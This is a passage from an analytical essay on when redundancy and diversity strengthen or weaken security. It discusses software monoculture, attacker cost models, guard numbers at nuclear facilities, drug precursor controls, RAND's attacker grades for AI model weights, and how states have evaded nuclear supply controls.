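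Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist, raised a different difficulty in a 2004 debate with Geer, reported by eWeek. Slammer had infected a tiny fraction of 1% of the machines on the Internet, but its traffic had measurably slowed the whole network. If so few machines could do this, Charney said, the world would need millions of operating systems rather than two. That goes too far, because even a second system would slow the spread of a worm that tries addresses at random. If half as many machines are vulnerable, the worm finds victims half as often. But Charney was right that a computer with a different operating system is still affected when infected machines clog the network they share.

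### Schneier's second thoughts

In 2010 Bruce Schneier, who wrote the 2003 report with six others, returned to the subject in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*. He says the original analysis makes sense as far as it goes but has three flaws.

First, as Ranum had pointed out, computers with the same software still differ in their networks, settings, patches and protective programs. Schneier's example is the Storm worm, which affected between one and ten million of more than a billion possible victims.

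His second criticism is that the report played down the drawbacks of diversity. Running two systems would not cost twice as much, since some skills overlap, but he thinks one system run by experts is far more secure than two run by administrators who know less about each.

One writer argues that two operating systems provide very little diversity compared with the hundreds of potato varieties in South America. He adds that a varied network may even be less secure, because an attacker can target its weakest component.

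Schneier still wrote that "monoculture is dangerous and diversity is important", but he considered it even more important to invest in protecting existing infrastructure. He also thought some uniformity was unavoidable, since computers must follow the same standards to communicate. Sommerfeld (2003), in *Monoculture*, had considered it more dangerous for everyone to run the same code than to follow the same standard, because most exploitable flaws come from mistakes in the code.

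Schneier's remark that two is little better than one seems too strong for the danger that worried Geer. In the example with 100 flaws, adding a second system cut the number that could affect every computer from 100 to ten. But the example assumes that the two systems share only ten flaws. If they shared 90, the number would fall only to 90.

Linux and Apple's operating system both follow the Unix tradition, so they may share more flaws than one would expect from their names. Different systems may also use the same component. For example, websites on otherwise different systems use OpenSSL, a free library of encryption code, to protect their traffic. Geer warned about this kind of reliance on common code in a 2014 article, which chicksdaddy summarised for the website Slashdot in *OpenSSL*. A useful count of shared flaws would therefore have to cover the whole installation, not just the operating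 system.

Microsoft had meanwhile changed in two ways that weakened the original case. Securosis' *Ranum's Right, for the Wrong Reasons* (2010) notes that much of the argument had been about a company with a culture of insecurity, and that Microsoft had since begun to take security seriously. Microsoft had also accepted part of Geer's reasoning. In 2006 it announced that Windows Vista would scramble its code to make attacks by viruses and worms harder, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). Customers could therefore have a little variety without managing a second product.

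### When the protection is the common cause

On 19 July 2024 about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed, and many could not restart. CrowdStrike, a security company, had accidentally caused the crashes by sending its customers a faulty routine update to the software that protects their machines. The magazine Prospect reports that airlines cancelled thousands of flights, banks and hospitals had serious problems, and emergency phone systems failed in several American states.

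Ordinary programs seldom bring down the whole computer when they fail, but security software can, because it needs access to the most sensitive parts of the machine to watch for attacks. It also needs frequent updates to recognise new attacks. This access and the frequent updates make it a better defence, but they also helped a single error do so much damage.

Prospect blames monoculture in general and Windows in particular, which runs on about 73% of desktop computers. CrowdStrike's own position seems more important, because its faulty update did not affect Windows users who had another company's security software. The 8.5 million affected machines were a tiny fraction of the world's computers, but almost 60% of the 500 largest American companies used CrowdStrike, so the failures hit organisations that many other people depend on. Market share across all computers would have been a very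 misleading guide to the risk.

The failure also exposes a weakness in the reply to Geer. Aucsmith and Schneier had both counted protective software among the things that make Windows computers differ, but the companies whose computers crashed were all running the same protective software.

### What a common design does well

A common design has large benefits, some of them for safety, so not every defence should have a rival. Duvick (1984) reports in *Genetic Diversity in Major Farm Crops on the Farm and in Reserve* that American corn yields had grown by about 3% a year for fifty years, even as reliance on a few varieties seemed to increase the risk of an epidemic. Uniformity also helped end the blight quickly. The crop had one fault, so researchers had only one cause to find and could correct it with one change to the seed.

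The same is true of software, where a repair to a common program can reach everyone who uses it. Good security engineers are scarce, and a hundred of them working on one system will probably find more of its flaws than ten would find in each of ten systems. Small products may have nobody looking for flaws.

These benefits depend on the repair reaching users, and Slammer infected machines that still lacked a patch released six months earlier. Automatic updates solve much of that problem, but they can deliver a mistake just as quickly, as happened with CrowdStrike. A company can reduce this risk by sending each update to a small group of machines first. The machines then differ for a few hours or days, which may be long enough to notice a fault, but most of them lack the repair during that time.

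A fallback is valuable for the same reason. Farmers recovered quickly because normal cytoplasm still existed and seed companies knew how to use it. If every other kind of corn had disappeared, finding the cause would have helped much less.

### Cheaper searches for flaws

By 2026, AI systems had made it easier for both attackers and defenders to search software for flaws, which weakens one of the protections that variety offers. By Cowan's reasoning, attacking ten different systems takes about ten times the effort of attacking one. A tool that cuts the effort of each search by nine-tenths cancels that advantage.

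States could already carry out the ten searches, so the change probably matters more for individuals and small groups. Obscure software has been somewhat safer from them because few people bothered to examine it, but that safety is likely to shrink.

Defenders can run the same searches and use AI to draft repairs. This may let a small team maintain a second system that it could not have managed before, which partly answers the objection that variety needs too many experts. But somebody still has to test and install each repair, and attackers can study a published repair to learn which flaw it fixes. If discovery speeds up more than installation, users of both common and rare systems will be exposed to known flaws for longer.

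The balance will probably depend on maintenance. A large company can search its product for flaws before release and send corrections to everyone, while two volunteers maintaining an obscure program may receive more reports of flaws than they can handle. Against ordinary attackers, that favours a few well-maintained designs over many neglected ones. There is still a case for a second system in hospitals and emergency services, because easier searches for flaws will not prevent every botched update.

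## When does variety give an attacker more ways in?

Whether variety helps depends on how the barriers are arranged and what the defender stands to lose. Using two operating systems can keep half of a city's emergency call centres working when an attack disables one of the systems. It does not protect a secret stored on both kinds of machine, because an attacker needs to break into only one kind to steal it.

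### In succession or side by side

Each independent barrier that a defender adds in succession makes joint failure less likely. Each alternative entry point makes a breach more likely, because one failure is enough. If ten entry points each fail independently with probability 0.02, the chance that at least one fails is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18

An attacker who can try them all therefore gets in about 18% of the time, although each entry point is 98% reliable.

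Common-cause failure badly weakens barriers that an attacker must pass in succession, but it helps the defender when any single failure lets the attacker in. If a building has ten doors and each fails one day in fifty, the building is open one day in fifty when the doors always fail together, but nearly one day in five when they fail independently.

A second independent barrier behind each door would cut the 18% to 0.4%, but the owner would have to pay for twenty barriers.

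### A hundred sites

Suppose a government has a hundred sites to protect. It can use one design everywhere, or ten independent designs at ten sites each. Each design has a one-in-ten chance of containing a flaw that lets an attacker into every site that uses it.

| | One design | Ten independent designs |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of sites lost | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of losing at least one site | 10% | 65% |
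| Chance of losing at least half | 10% | 0.16% |
| Chance of losing all 100 | 10% | One in ten billion |

The average loss is the same under both plans, so the choice depends on how total damage grows with the number of sites lost. If the sites are warehouses of ordinary goods, each loss does about as much damage as the last, and a government that cares only about the average has no reason to prefer either plan.

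If the sites are emergency hospitals, the hundredth loss is far worse than the first, because by then patients have nowhere else to go. Suppose the damage grows with the square of the number of sites lost. The average damage is 1,000 units with the single design and 190 with the ten designs.

But if each site holds enough hazardous material for a weapon, the first loss may do nearly all the harm. Ten different designs are then six and a half times as likely to lead to disaster as a single shared design. Variety still helps when disaster requires losing every site.

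A government with two good designs can also install both at every site, so that an attacker must defeat both. The chance of losing any site is then 1%. If it instead installs each design at half the sites, the chance of losing every site is still 1%, but the chance of losing at least some is 19%. Installing both everywhere is better if the government can afford twice as many barriers.

Banks face a related problem. A bank that spreads its money over many kinds of asset is less likely to fail, but if all banks spread it in the same way, they end up with similar assets and can fail together. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* points out that what is safest for each bank may therefore not be best for the system. An economy copes much better with isolated failures, so a regulator may prefer banks that are individually a little riskier but differ from one another.

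### The lowest wall and the highest

So far the quality of each barrier has been fixed. In practice, different people decide how much to spend on each one, and their decisions depend on what they expect from the others.

Economists treat this as a problem of public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they contribute. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the level of a public good isn't always the sum of the contributions to it. It can instead equal the smallest contribution (the weakest-link rule) or the largest (the best-shot rule).

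Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the rules with a city's defences. Everyone's safety depends on the laziest builder if the city has one wall that an enemy can cross at its lowest point, and on the most energetic builder if it has several walls and only the highest matters.

When a defence has several alternative entry points and the attacker can find the weakest, the defence is only as strong as that one (the weakest-link rule). When the attacker must pass several barriers in succession, the defence is only as strong as the strongest barrier (the best-shot rule) if they all take the same ability to overcome, but not otherwise. For example, an enemy with a ladder long enough for the highest wall can also climb the lower ones, but a moat might still stop him.

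Hirshleifer found that people contribute too little under both rules, but that the shortfall is smaller under the weakest-link rule, because nobody can leave the work to others if a gap in their own section lets the enemy in. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, with participants who contributed in turn. As predicted, participants free rode least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule.

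This is encouraging for alternative entry points, provided that everyone cares about the result. In Varian's model, the participant with the lowest benefit-cost ratio determines the reliability of a weakest-link system, and nobody else has a reason to do more.

Suppose two countries each value safety at 100, and an effort of x by both keeps them safe with probability 1 − e⁻ˣ. A country whose effort costs c per unit will stop adding effort when safety reaches 1 − c/100. If effort costs the first country 5 per unit and the second 20, the first would like 95% safety and the second 80%, and they end up with 80% because safety depends on effort by both.

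The best level for the two countries together is 87.5%. If they move to it, the first gains about 5 and the second loses about 2, so the second will refuse unless somebody compels or pays it. The first could pay it 3 and still be better off.

Varian also found that weakest-link systems become less reliable as participants with different costs join, because a larger group is likely to include someone with a very high cost. If all the participants are identical, their number makes no difference, so in this model the loss of reliability comes from the differences in cost.

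### The case for a common minimum

An attacker has more ways in when export rules differ between countries and customer checks differ between suppliers. A buyer refused by one country can apply in another, and a customer who fails one supplier's checks can send the same order to a competitor, as can happen with companies that make DNA to order.

Suppose ten companies sell a restricted item. Nine of them miss a dishonest order 2% of the time, and the tenth misses half of such orders. A dishonest buyer who tries all ten succeeds 58% of the time. If the nine careful companies halve their miss rate at considerable expense, the buyer still succeeds 54% of the time. Raising the tenth company to the others' original standard instead would cut the figure to 18%, which is the basic argument for a common minimum standard.

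A careless supplier has little reason to improve on its own, because it pays for the checks while most of the harm from a bad sale falls on strangers. Grossklags (2008) describes an even worse incentive, adding a "weakest-target" game to the three games that economists already used. Players in this game try to stay just above the lowest level of protection. That may be enough for a householder who wants burglars to choose another house, but it doesn't protect the street as a whole.

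Varian's remedy is a legal standard of care. If the system fails, only participants who fell short of the standard must pay for the others' losses. He shows that strict liability, under which somebody pays regardless of how careful they were, does not work in general for weakest-link systems. These systems need everyone to take care, and a party who expects full compensation has no reason to do so.

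If each country expects the others to do little, its own best choice is to do little, and they can all get stuck at a low level. A published standard also helps here, by giving them a level to coordinate on. A visible first move does the same, because in Varian's model participants who act in turn reach the highest level that the least willing of them would choose.

Courts cannot easily impose such a rule on governments, so an international minimum probably has to rely on payments, technical help or market access. Attackers can also still get in through a supplier outside the agreement, however strict the rules are for everyone else.

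Even if every company complies perfectly, a dishonest buyer still has the 18% chance of success, because the buyer can try ten equally careful companies. The companies could remove most of this risk by telling one another whom they have refused. A buyer who must stop after the first refusal succeeds only 2% of the time, though using false names would raise that figure.

Companies can meet a common minimum with different methods, but variety does not have its usual advantage here. If all ten companies missed exactly the same 2% of orders, a buyer who tried all of them would succeed 2% of the time. A single screening list can therefore be better where one sale is enough for disaster, if it is as good as the lists it replaces.

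### More guards, less security?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American nuclear facilities came under pressure to hire more guards. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make the facilities less secure through common-cause failure, shirking and overcompensation.

Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes the article, including Sagan's comparison with aircraft engines. A second engine keeps the plane flying if the first one stops, but it could also catch fire and destroy the plane. Sagan assumed that 40% of engine failures disable all the other engines. Suppose each engine also has a one in a hundred chance of failing on a flight, which is far higher than for real engines. A plane with one engine would then crash on 1.0% of flights, one with two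 engines on 0.8%, one with three on 1.2% and one with four on 1.6%. According to Sagan, Boeing made a similar calculation before it gave the 777 two engines.

Each engine is thus a successive barrier against losing power, since all the engines must fail before it is lost, and also an alternative entry point for fire. An extra guard likewise gives outside attackers one more person to defeat, but also gives anyone looking for an accomplice one more person to try to recruit. If one guard in a thousand would help a thief, a force of fifty has about a 5% chance of including such a guard, and a force of a hundred has nearly a 10% chance.

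*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, cites a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities. That figure doesn't show whether facilities with more guards suffer more thefts.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that extra guards can also make a traitor less dangerous. If five guards face three attackers and one guard changes sides, the defenders are in serious trouble, but with twenty guards, one traitor should make little difference. A larger force can also apply a two-person rule, so that nobody does a critical task alone. A thief then needs two accomplices in the right place, so the guards are again successive barriers rather than alternative ways in.

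Sagan's second reason was shirking, or leaving the work to others. In his model, as Bunn describes it, one guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Combined effectiveness peaks at about 84% with two guards and falls to zero with six. Bunn instead multiplied each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for every guard added. Combined effectiveness then peaks at about 92% with five guards and is still about 70% with fifteen. With a multiplier of 0.95, it rises to almost 100% and remains there with fifteen guards.

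The result therefore depends almost entirely on an assumption about how people behave, and Bunn knew of no public data that could settle it. Some of the evidence he cites suggests the opposite. Guards at some American plants had told interviewers that they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned, and more colleagues might persuade them to stay. But Bunn also thought that hurried recruitment could weaken background checks and reduce training, and that making existing guards work longer hours instead could tire them out.

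Experiments on shirking have given mixed results. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) asked volunteers to look for rare targets in images that imitated breast scans, either alone or as the first or second of two inspectors. When the second inspector could not see the first one's marks, neither slacked. When the marks were visible, the second inspector spent 7.0 seconds on each image and the first 8.9, compared with 7.6 for people working alone. But in the final part of that experiment, pairs still found 67% of the targets, while solo inspectors found only 36%, though the pairs also raised more false alarms.

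Cymek also reviews earlier experiments in which two people watched an automated system at the same time, as guards at one post would. Those people did check less, and in one study the pairs together checked no more than a single person did. Shirking seems more likely when people share a watch than when they take turns. This moderately supports Sagan's argument about guards but counts against applying it to every double check.

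Sagan's third reason, overcompensation, means taking more risks because a backup exists. His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather stiffened two rubber seals in a booster joint. The night before the launch, managers at the company that made the boosters dropped their support for a delay after an official reminded them of the second seal. Others blame pressure to launch on time, or rules that had gradually made danger look acceptable, so the accident is weak evidence for overcompensation. It is much better evidence that the two similar seals were not independent, because the cold affected both.

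*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) models Sagan's three reasons in a computer simulation. Common-cause failure made extra guards counterproductive, and shirking made that effect worse. Overcompensation alone did not make extra guards counterproductive, but it left the system more exposed to common-cause failure. The simulation kept the capacity to supervise guards fixed as the force grew, so each round of hiring made infiltration easier. This assumption is realistic for a plant that hires in a panic, but a plant can avoid the problem by expanding vetting as it hires.

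Ghaffarzadegan also reports an objection by Apostolakis, who doubted that extra guards are redundant, because one guard may not be able to do the whole job. Against a large attack, guards share a single task and their efforts add up. Sagan's argument is then weaker, because a facility with too few guards has no redundancy.

Sagan said at a panel (transcribed in CISAC, 2017) that his exchange with Bunn was largely theoretical and that they had recognised a lack of good empirical work on insider threats. His argument is a sound warning that extra guards can backfire, but it does not show that they usually do.

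The risk from adding a barrier depends on what that barrier can do when it fails. A second padlock on a chain cannot open the first, but at the Fermi reactor in the United States, Farnam Street recounts, a safety device broke off and blocked the flow of coolant. CrowdStrike's security software crashed the computers it was protecting. Guards with keys and weapons, inspectors who may copy secrets, and administrators who can switch off an alarm pose the same kind of risk.

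## What changes when the attacker can choose another route?

The smugglers at the parcel depot have so far packed contraband without knowing what the scanner or the dog would miss. Suppose one of them learns that the scanner often misses thin sheets lying flat, and then sends only those. Two scanners of the same type miss 67% of this smuggler's parcels, about ten times their average of 6.8%. A scanner and a dog together miss only 1.6%, because the dog detects flat sheets as well as it detects other contraband.

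A smuggler who knows only that airtight tins defeat the dog does no better. Replacing the second scanner with a dog cuts this smuggler's chance of success by a factor of 41, compared with 19 for people who pack at random. Diversity therefore helps even more against an attacker with one good method than against chance.

### Paying for two methods

A smuggler with more money can seal flat sheets inside an airtight tin. If neither trick interferes with the other, the scanner and the dog each miss the parcel with probability 0.82, and together they miss 67% of such parcels, the same share as two scanners did. Using a dog instead of a second scanner only makes the smuggler pay for a second trick. If the flat packing cost $2,000 in trial and error and the tins cost $3,000, the scheme costs $5,000.

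Independent barriers multiply the protection against accidents, but an attacker who prepares a separate method for each barrier faces only the sum of their costs. Ten different barriers that each take $3,000 to defeat cost the attacker $30,000, which would deter most individuals but hardly matters to a state.

The tricks may also conflict. A metal tin shows up clearly on an X-ray, so the smuggler might need another way of packing that gets past both the scanner and the dog, and there may not be one. A defender choosing a second barrier should therefore ask whether the trick that defeats the first would make the second more likely to catch the attacker.

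Attackers can sometimes rely on repeated attempts instead of preparation. If each parcel has a 1.6% chance of getting through, a smuggler needs to send about 42 for an even chance that at least one does. This is practical if the contraband is cheap and the sender is anonymous, but not if the first seizure leads to an arrest.

### What closing a route achieves

The same reasoning applies to chokepoints. Suppose three routes lead to the same dangerous capability, costing $1 million, $20 million and $400 million, and every attacker takes the cheapest one available.

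| Attacker's budget | All routes open | First route closed | First two closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1 million | Cannot proceed | Cannot proceed | Cannot proceed |
| $1–20 million | Pays $1 million | Stopped | Stopped |
| $20–400 million | Pays $1 million | Pays $20 million | Stopped |
| Over $400 million | Pays $1 million | Pays $20 million | Pays $400 million |

Closing the first route stops only attackers with between $1 million and $20 million. Those with less could not have proceeded anyway, and those with more pay an extra $19 million. In general, a control stops attackers who could afford the cheapest route before it was imposed but cannot afford the cheapest route that remains.

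Closing the $20 million route alone therefore stops nobody. There is also no point in making the first route cost $30 million, because attackers will switch to the second once the first costs more than $20 million.

A control like this may still stop nearly everyone. If 95 of 100 would-be attackers have between $1 million and $20 million, it stops those 95. The other five are probably states or very rich groups, and whether the control has removed most of the danger depends on what they intend.

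The prices can also fall. Much of the $400 million may be research that only the first user has to pay for. If that user sells the plans and followers can build from them for $10 million, the control on the first route no longer stops anyone with more than $10 million.

### Delay and exposure

Attackers who can afford a substitute route also pay for it in time. Suppose it takes eight years, and other governments have a 10% chance each year of discovering the programme. The chance that it stays hidden to the end is

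0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

If the controlled route would have taken two years, the programme would have had an 81% chance of staying hidden. The control did not stop the attacker, but it raised the chance of a warning from 19% to 57%.

This assumes all programmes are equally easy to find. If half of them have a 2% chance of discovery each year and the other half 18%, the average is still 10%, but 53% stay hidden for eight years instead of 43%. Uneven difficulty helps the attacker here for the same reason as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. A programme that has escaped notice for several years is probably one of the well-hidden ones.

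The substitute may also work badly. A weapon that fails half the time needs a larger stockpile or more tests, and tests are hard to hide. During the delay, defenders can prepare, and the government that wanted the weapon may lose power or change its mind. But a warning is useful only if somebody acts on it, and the eight years are wasted if everyone assumes the control has solved the problem. This applies equally to controls on nuclear supplies, biological agents and AI chips.

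### Metal detectors and hijackers

The cost model assumes that attackers notice when one route becomes more expensive and move to another. Terrorism provides one test of this assumption. The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* describes a 1978 study in which William Landes found far fewer hijackings after American airports installed metal detectors in 1973. But a count of hijackings cannot show whether the would-be hijackers gave up or switched to another kind of attack.

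Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, examined whether terrorists switched to other types of attack. They used quarterly counts of each type of transnational terrorist attack from 1968 to 1988. Their method, vector autoregression, predicts the number of attacks of each type from the recent history of all the types, so it can detect one type rising as another falls. They also tested whether the numbers shifted when each of six policies took effect.

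Metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats. But kidnappings and assassinations increased, as did sieges in which terrorists held hostages inside a building. *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism* (Sandler, Enders and Cauley, 1990) had already reported a shift from hijackings to other kinds of hostage-taking. It also found that international agreements had no discernible effect on terrorism.

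Under the cost model, the routes required similar resources. A group that has the people and weapons to seize an aircraft can probably kidnap an official with few additional resources.

The shift could still have been an improvement, since a hijacking can endanger hundreds of people and an assassination usually has one target. But according to NSF, the American science-funding agency, Sandler concluded that for attacks in general, terrorists who targeted people instead of facilities may have caused fewer recorded incidents but more harm to people.

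Not everyone accepts that attackers usually switch. *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion* (Hsu and Apel, 2015) cites a long tradition of research on ordinary crime which finds that displacement is "far from inevitable" and depends on the details of the crime. Prevention often reduces crime even in places it did not cover. Motives probably matter too, since somebody who hijacked a plane to reach another country would gain nothing from an assassination.

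The evidence that hijackings fell is stronger than the evidence that attackers switched to other methods. A systematic review summarised by Public Safety Canada found almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism measures. It concluded that metal detectors reduce hijackings, but only that they may push terrorists towards other attacks. Enders and Sandler's result also depends on a policy that began at one time, so its effects are hard to separate from those of other events in the same period.

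### Ingredients for illegal drugs

Controls on drug precursors offer more cases. Precursors are the chemicals used to make a drug, and many of them also have legitimate uses. *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets* (Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, 2025) reviewed 26 studies covering 37 controls on precursors and other production chemicals. All but two of the studies were interrupted time series, which compare trends in outcomes such as price or hospital admissions before and after a control begins. The reviewers counted 14 controls that worked and 23 that did not.

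One of the sharpest effects came in 1995, when US authorities closed a company that had been diverting ingredients to methamphetamine producers. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) found in *The War on Drugs* that the price tripled and purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50% and admissions for drug treatment by 35%.

The price returned to its earlier level within four months, and purity and hospital admissions nearly returned to theirs within 18 months. The closure severely disrupted the market because so few companies distributed the ingredients, and the recovery suggests that producers found substitutes. The control still kept many people out of hospital before the market recovered.

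Cocaine matches the model of three routes even more closely. In 1989 the United States restricted a chemical that cocaine producers used, but the effects lasted only one or two years. In the early 2000s, American production and exports of a direct substitute surged. The government restricted the substitute too in 2006. The price of cocaine then doubled, and the number of Americans who had used it in the past year fell by 32%. The studies found little or no recovery over the next five to eight years. On these figures, closing the second route achieved much more than closing the first.

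Giommoni and colleagues think methamphetamine recovers faster because its producers can change their process or ingredients and move their operations easily. Heroin and cocaine producers have fewer substitutes and cannot relocate as easily. The reviewers say the effects on methamphetamine typically lasted between four months and two years, but some they list lasted longer. After Mexico closed a rogue supplier in 2007, past-year use in the United States fell by 35% and had only partly recovered when the data ended in 2014.

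Some of these results are so large that the reviewers want more evidence. They point out that every country's cocaine comes from South America, so if the 2006 rule caused the American shortage, similar shortages should have appeared elsewhere. A single team also produced much of the evidence, including twelve studies that Giommoni examined separately in *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets*. The reviewers saw a high risk that other events had influenced the results in seven of the 26 studies.

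### Who is left after a control

Many failed controls closed a route that large producers did not use. American states restricted pharmacy sales of medicines that small laboratories turned into methamphetamine. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective*, compared states that passed these laws at different times. They found that the laws cut the number of laboratories by 36%, but found no evidence that people used less of the drug. Mississippi went further and required a prescription. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker compared Mississippi with a weighted combination of other states and found fewer small laboratories but no effect on the price of methamphetamine.

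Imports explain much of this. Giommoni and colleagues cite Freylejer and Orr's estimate that the state laws raised the cost of making methamphetamine in the United States by 114% to 190%. Buyers turned to supplies from Mexico, which were only a little more expensive than domestic methamphetamine had been before the laws. This switch cancelled 62% to 83% of the price rise that would otherwise have followed.

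The controls also changed who supplied methamphetamine. The Czech Republic had many small producers before it tightened its rules. Petruželka and Barták (2020), in *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market*, found that arrests and poisonings needing hospital treatment did not fall afterwards, but that organised groups and foreign nationals became more involved. The rules had left the market to producers who could find ingredients abroad.

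For weapons, most of the benefit of a control might come from stopping small producers. When a control closes one drug laboratory, its customers buy from another, so total supply may hardly change, but stopping a would-be poisoner leaves no customers for someone else to supply. Drug producers also make many batches and learn quickly from failures, whereas a secret weapons programme may have few chances to test its product. The drug studies therefore probably understate what a similar control could do against individuals and small groups. They are less reassuring about states, which can keep paying for a programme that would bankrupt a drug producer.

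One of the apparent failures may have been a useful precaution. In 2005 the United States restricted certain chemical mixtures that heroin producers did not commonly use, and the price and purity of heroin did not change. Closing a $20 million route likewise has no immediate effect while a $1 million route is still open. But the producers might have turned to the mixtures if their usual ingredient had become scarce, and the rule removed that option.

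Newer drugs may be harder to control. Producers can now order chemicals designed to fall outside the legal lists, and Brookings (2024) cites the wide range of substitute precursors as one reason synthetic drugs are harder to police than plant-based ones. The review includes no controls more recent than 2010 and no studies of fentanyl, so the successes of the 1990s are a poor guide to what a new list would achieve.

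### Grading attackers by their resources

To apply the cost model, a defender needs to know what different attackers can spend. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) provides one of the more detailed scales for this. Weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's restrictions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the scale's five grades.

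| Grade | People | Time | Budget for one operation | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| 2 | One, broadly capable | Weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers |
| 3 | Ten professionals, or an insider | Months | $1 million | Crime syndicates, disgruntled employees |
| 4 | A hundred | A year | $10 million | Many intelligence agencies |
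| 5 | A thousand | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 methods of attack, from cracking passwords to a military takeover. They used the experts' estimates to score how feasible each method was for each of five grades of attacker. They then assigned each defence to the lowest level of security at which it would be needed. Eight methods were probably infeasible for the first three grades but feasible for at least one of the top two, so a company that expects only criminals can avoid paying to guard against those eight.

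RAND acknowledges that a single scale simplifies a great deal. Grade 3, for example, includes both an employee with no budget and a criminal group with $1 million, though the employee may have better access. The researchers grouped them because the defences against each, although different, cost about the same.

The scores also describe one operation at a time, but the leading states can each carry out more than a hundred grade 4 operations a year. If each operation had an independent 2% chance of success against some company, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts would be 87%.

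Budgets are a particularly uncertain guide to what states can do. Finding or buying an unknown flaw in a web browser might cost $500,000, but a state that already has one can reuse it for very little, so an attack that needs such a flaw may cost the state much less than that. The experts disagreed more about the top two grades than about the others. RAND expects advanced attackers to have methods that security specialists have never seen, so its scores for them may well be too low.

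The grades measure an attacker's ability to steal a model. Their largest omission for this question is that a capable attacker could train its own instead. RAND notes that this takes computing power, data and expertise, and cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, a leading model of 2023. A grade 5 budget is more than ten times that amount. Even perfect security around GPT-4's weights would therefore not have stopped a state that could obtain the chips and engineers from building a similar model.

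## Have states got round nuclear supply controls by other technical routes?

Nuclear weapons provide the longest record of what states do when others refuse to sell them something. Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which can sustain the chain reaction behind a nuclear explosion, so governments have tried hardest to control this material. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) identifies producing it as the most difficult step in building a nuclear weapon.

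Nuclear weapons can be made from plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Acton, in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*, mentions a few other usable fissile materials but considers these two by far the most significant. Plutonium forms in reactors, and a reprocessing plant separates it from the spent fuel. Enrichment plants produce highly enriched uranium by concentrating the rarer form of uranium that a weapon needs. Controls that block only one material leave the other route open. North Korea used plutonium for its first test in 2006 and also developed uranium enrichment.

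There are several ways to enrich uranium too. An older process, gaseous diffusion, was so difficult and expensive that only wealthy, technologically advanced countries could use it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Centrifuges and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation*. Gas centrifuges, which are fast-spinning machines, made enrichment possible for more countries as strong materials and precise machine tools spread. Documents at the National Security Archive show that American officials worried about centrifuges from early on, partly because West German and Dutch research on them was unclassified.

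Governments rely on two main tools, sales controls and inspections. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which formed after India's nuclear explosion in 1974, keep common lists of the nuclear equipment and dual-use goods they control. Inspections by the IAEA, known as safeguards, check that a country has not diverted its declared nuclear material to weapons. Acton compares safeguards to burglar alarms rather than door locks, because they can expose a weapons programme but cannot physically stop it.

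The chokepoint works well against terrorists and criminals. Acton says most experts agree that such groups could not make fissile material, so they would have to steal or buy it. He estimates that enriching uranium on a meaningful scale would cost a state at least a few hundred million dollars. In the model of three routes, that cost excludes all but the richest attackers.

### Iraq revives a discarded process

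After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq turned to uranium enrichment. Suppliers mainly watched for equipment used in reprocessing and newer enrichment processes. Iraq's largest effort used electromagnetic separation, a method the United States had used during the Second World War and then dropped as inefficient. American publications had described the method, and much of the equipment had ordinary industrial uses.

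Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which all but five members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspection. But in practice, inspectors visited the sites that Iraq had declared. Acton thinks the system's designers assumed that nobody could hide anything as large as fissile material production.

The electromagnetic programme ran for about nine years before the Gulf War of 1991. The ceasefire terms gave inspectors much wider powers. A defector described the process, the United States supplied satellite photographs, and inspectors caught lorries carrying equipment away from a site. Iraq then admitted to the programme.

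Iraq had got round the controls but had not produced enough material for a weapon. The war ended the attempt, so nobody can say whether or when the old process would have succeeded.

Iraq was also developing centrifuges, with components from Western companies. This was arguably the worse failure for the suppliers, since centrifuges were what they had been trying to control. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which had not met since 1978, now became active again and tightened its rules. In 1997 the IAEA's board endorsed a model agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice. By 2014 it was in force in 118 of the 184 NPT members without nuclear weapons.

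### Pakistan and the Khan network

Pakistan first hoped to make plutonium, using a reprocessing plant bought from France. American pressure helped to end the sale, and Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* suggests that this may have turned Pakistan towards enrichment. The dates only partly support this explanation, because Pakistan was already working on centrifuges in 1976, two years before France finally withdrew.

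A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for a contractor of Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company, and took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan. Pakistan then bought parts separately from European firms, and many of these parts were not yet on the supplier states' common control lists.

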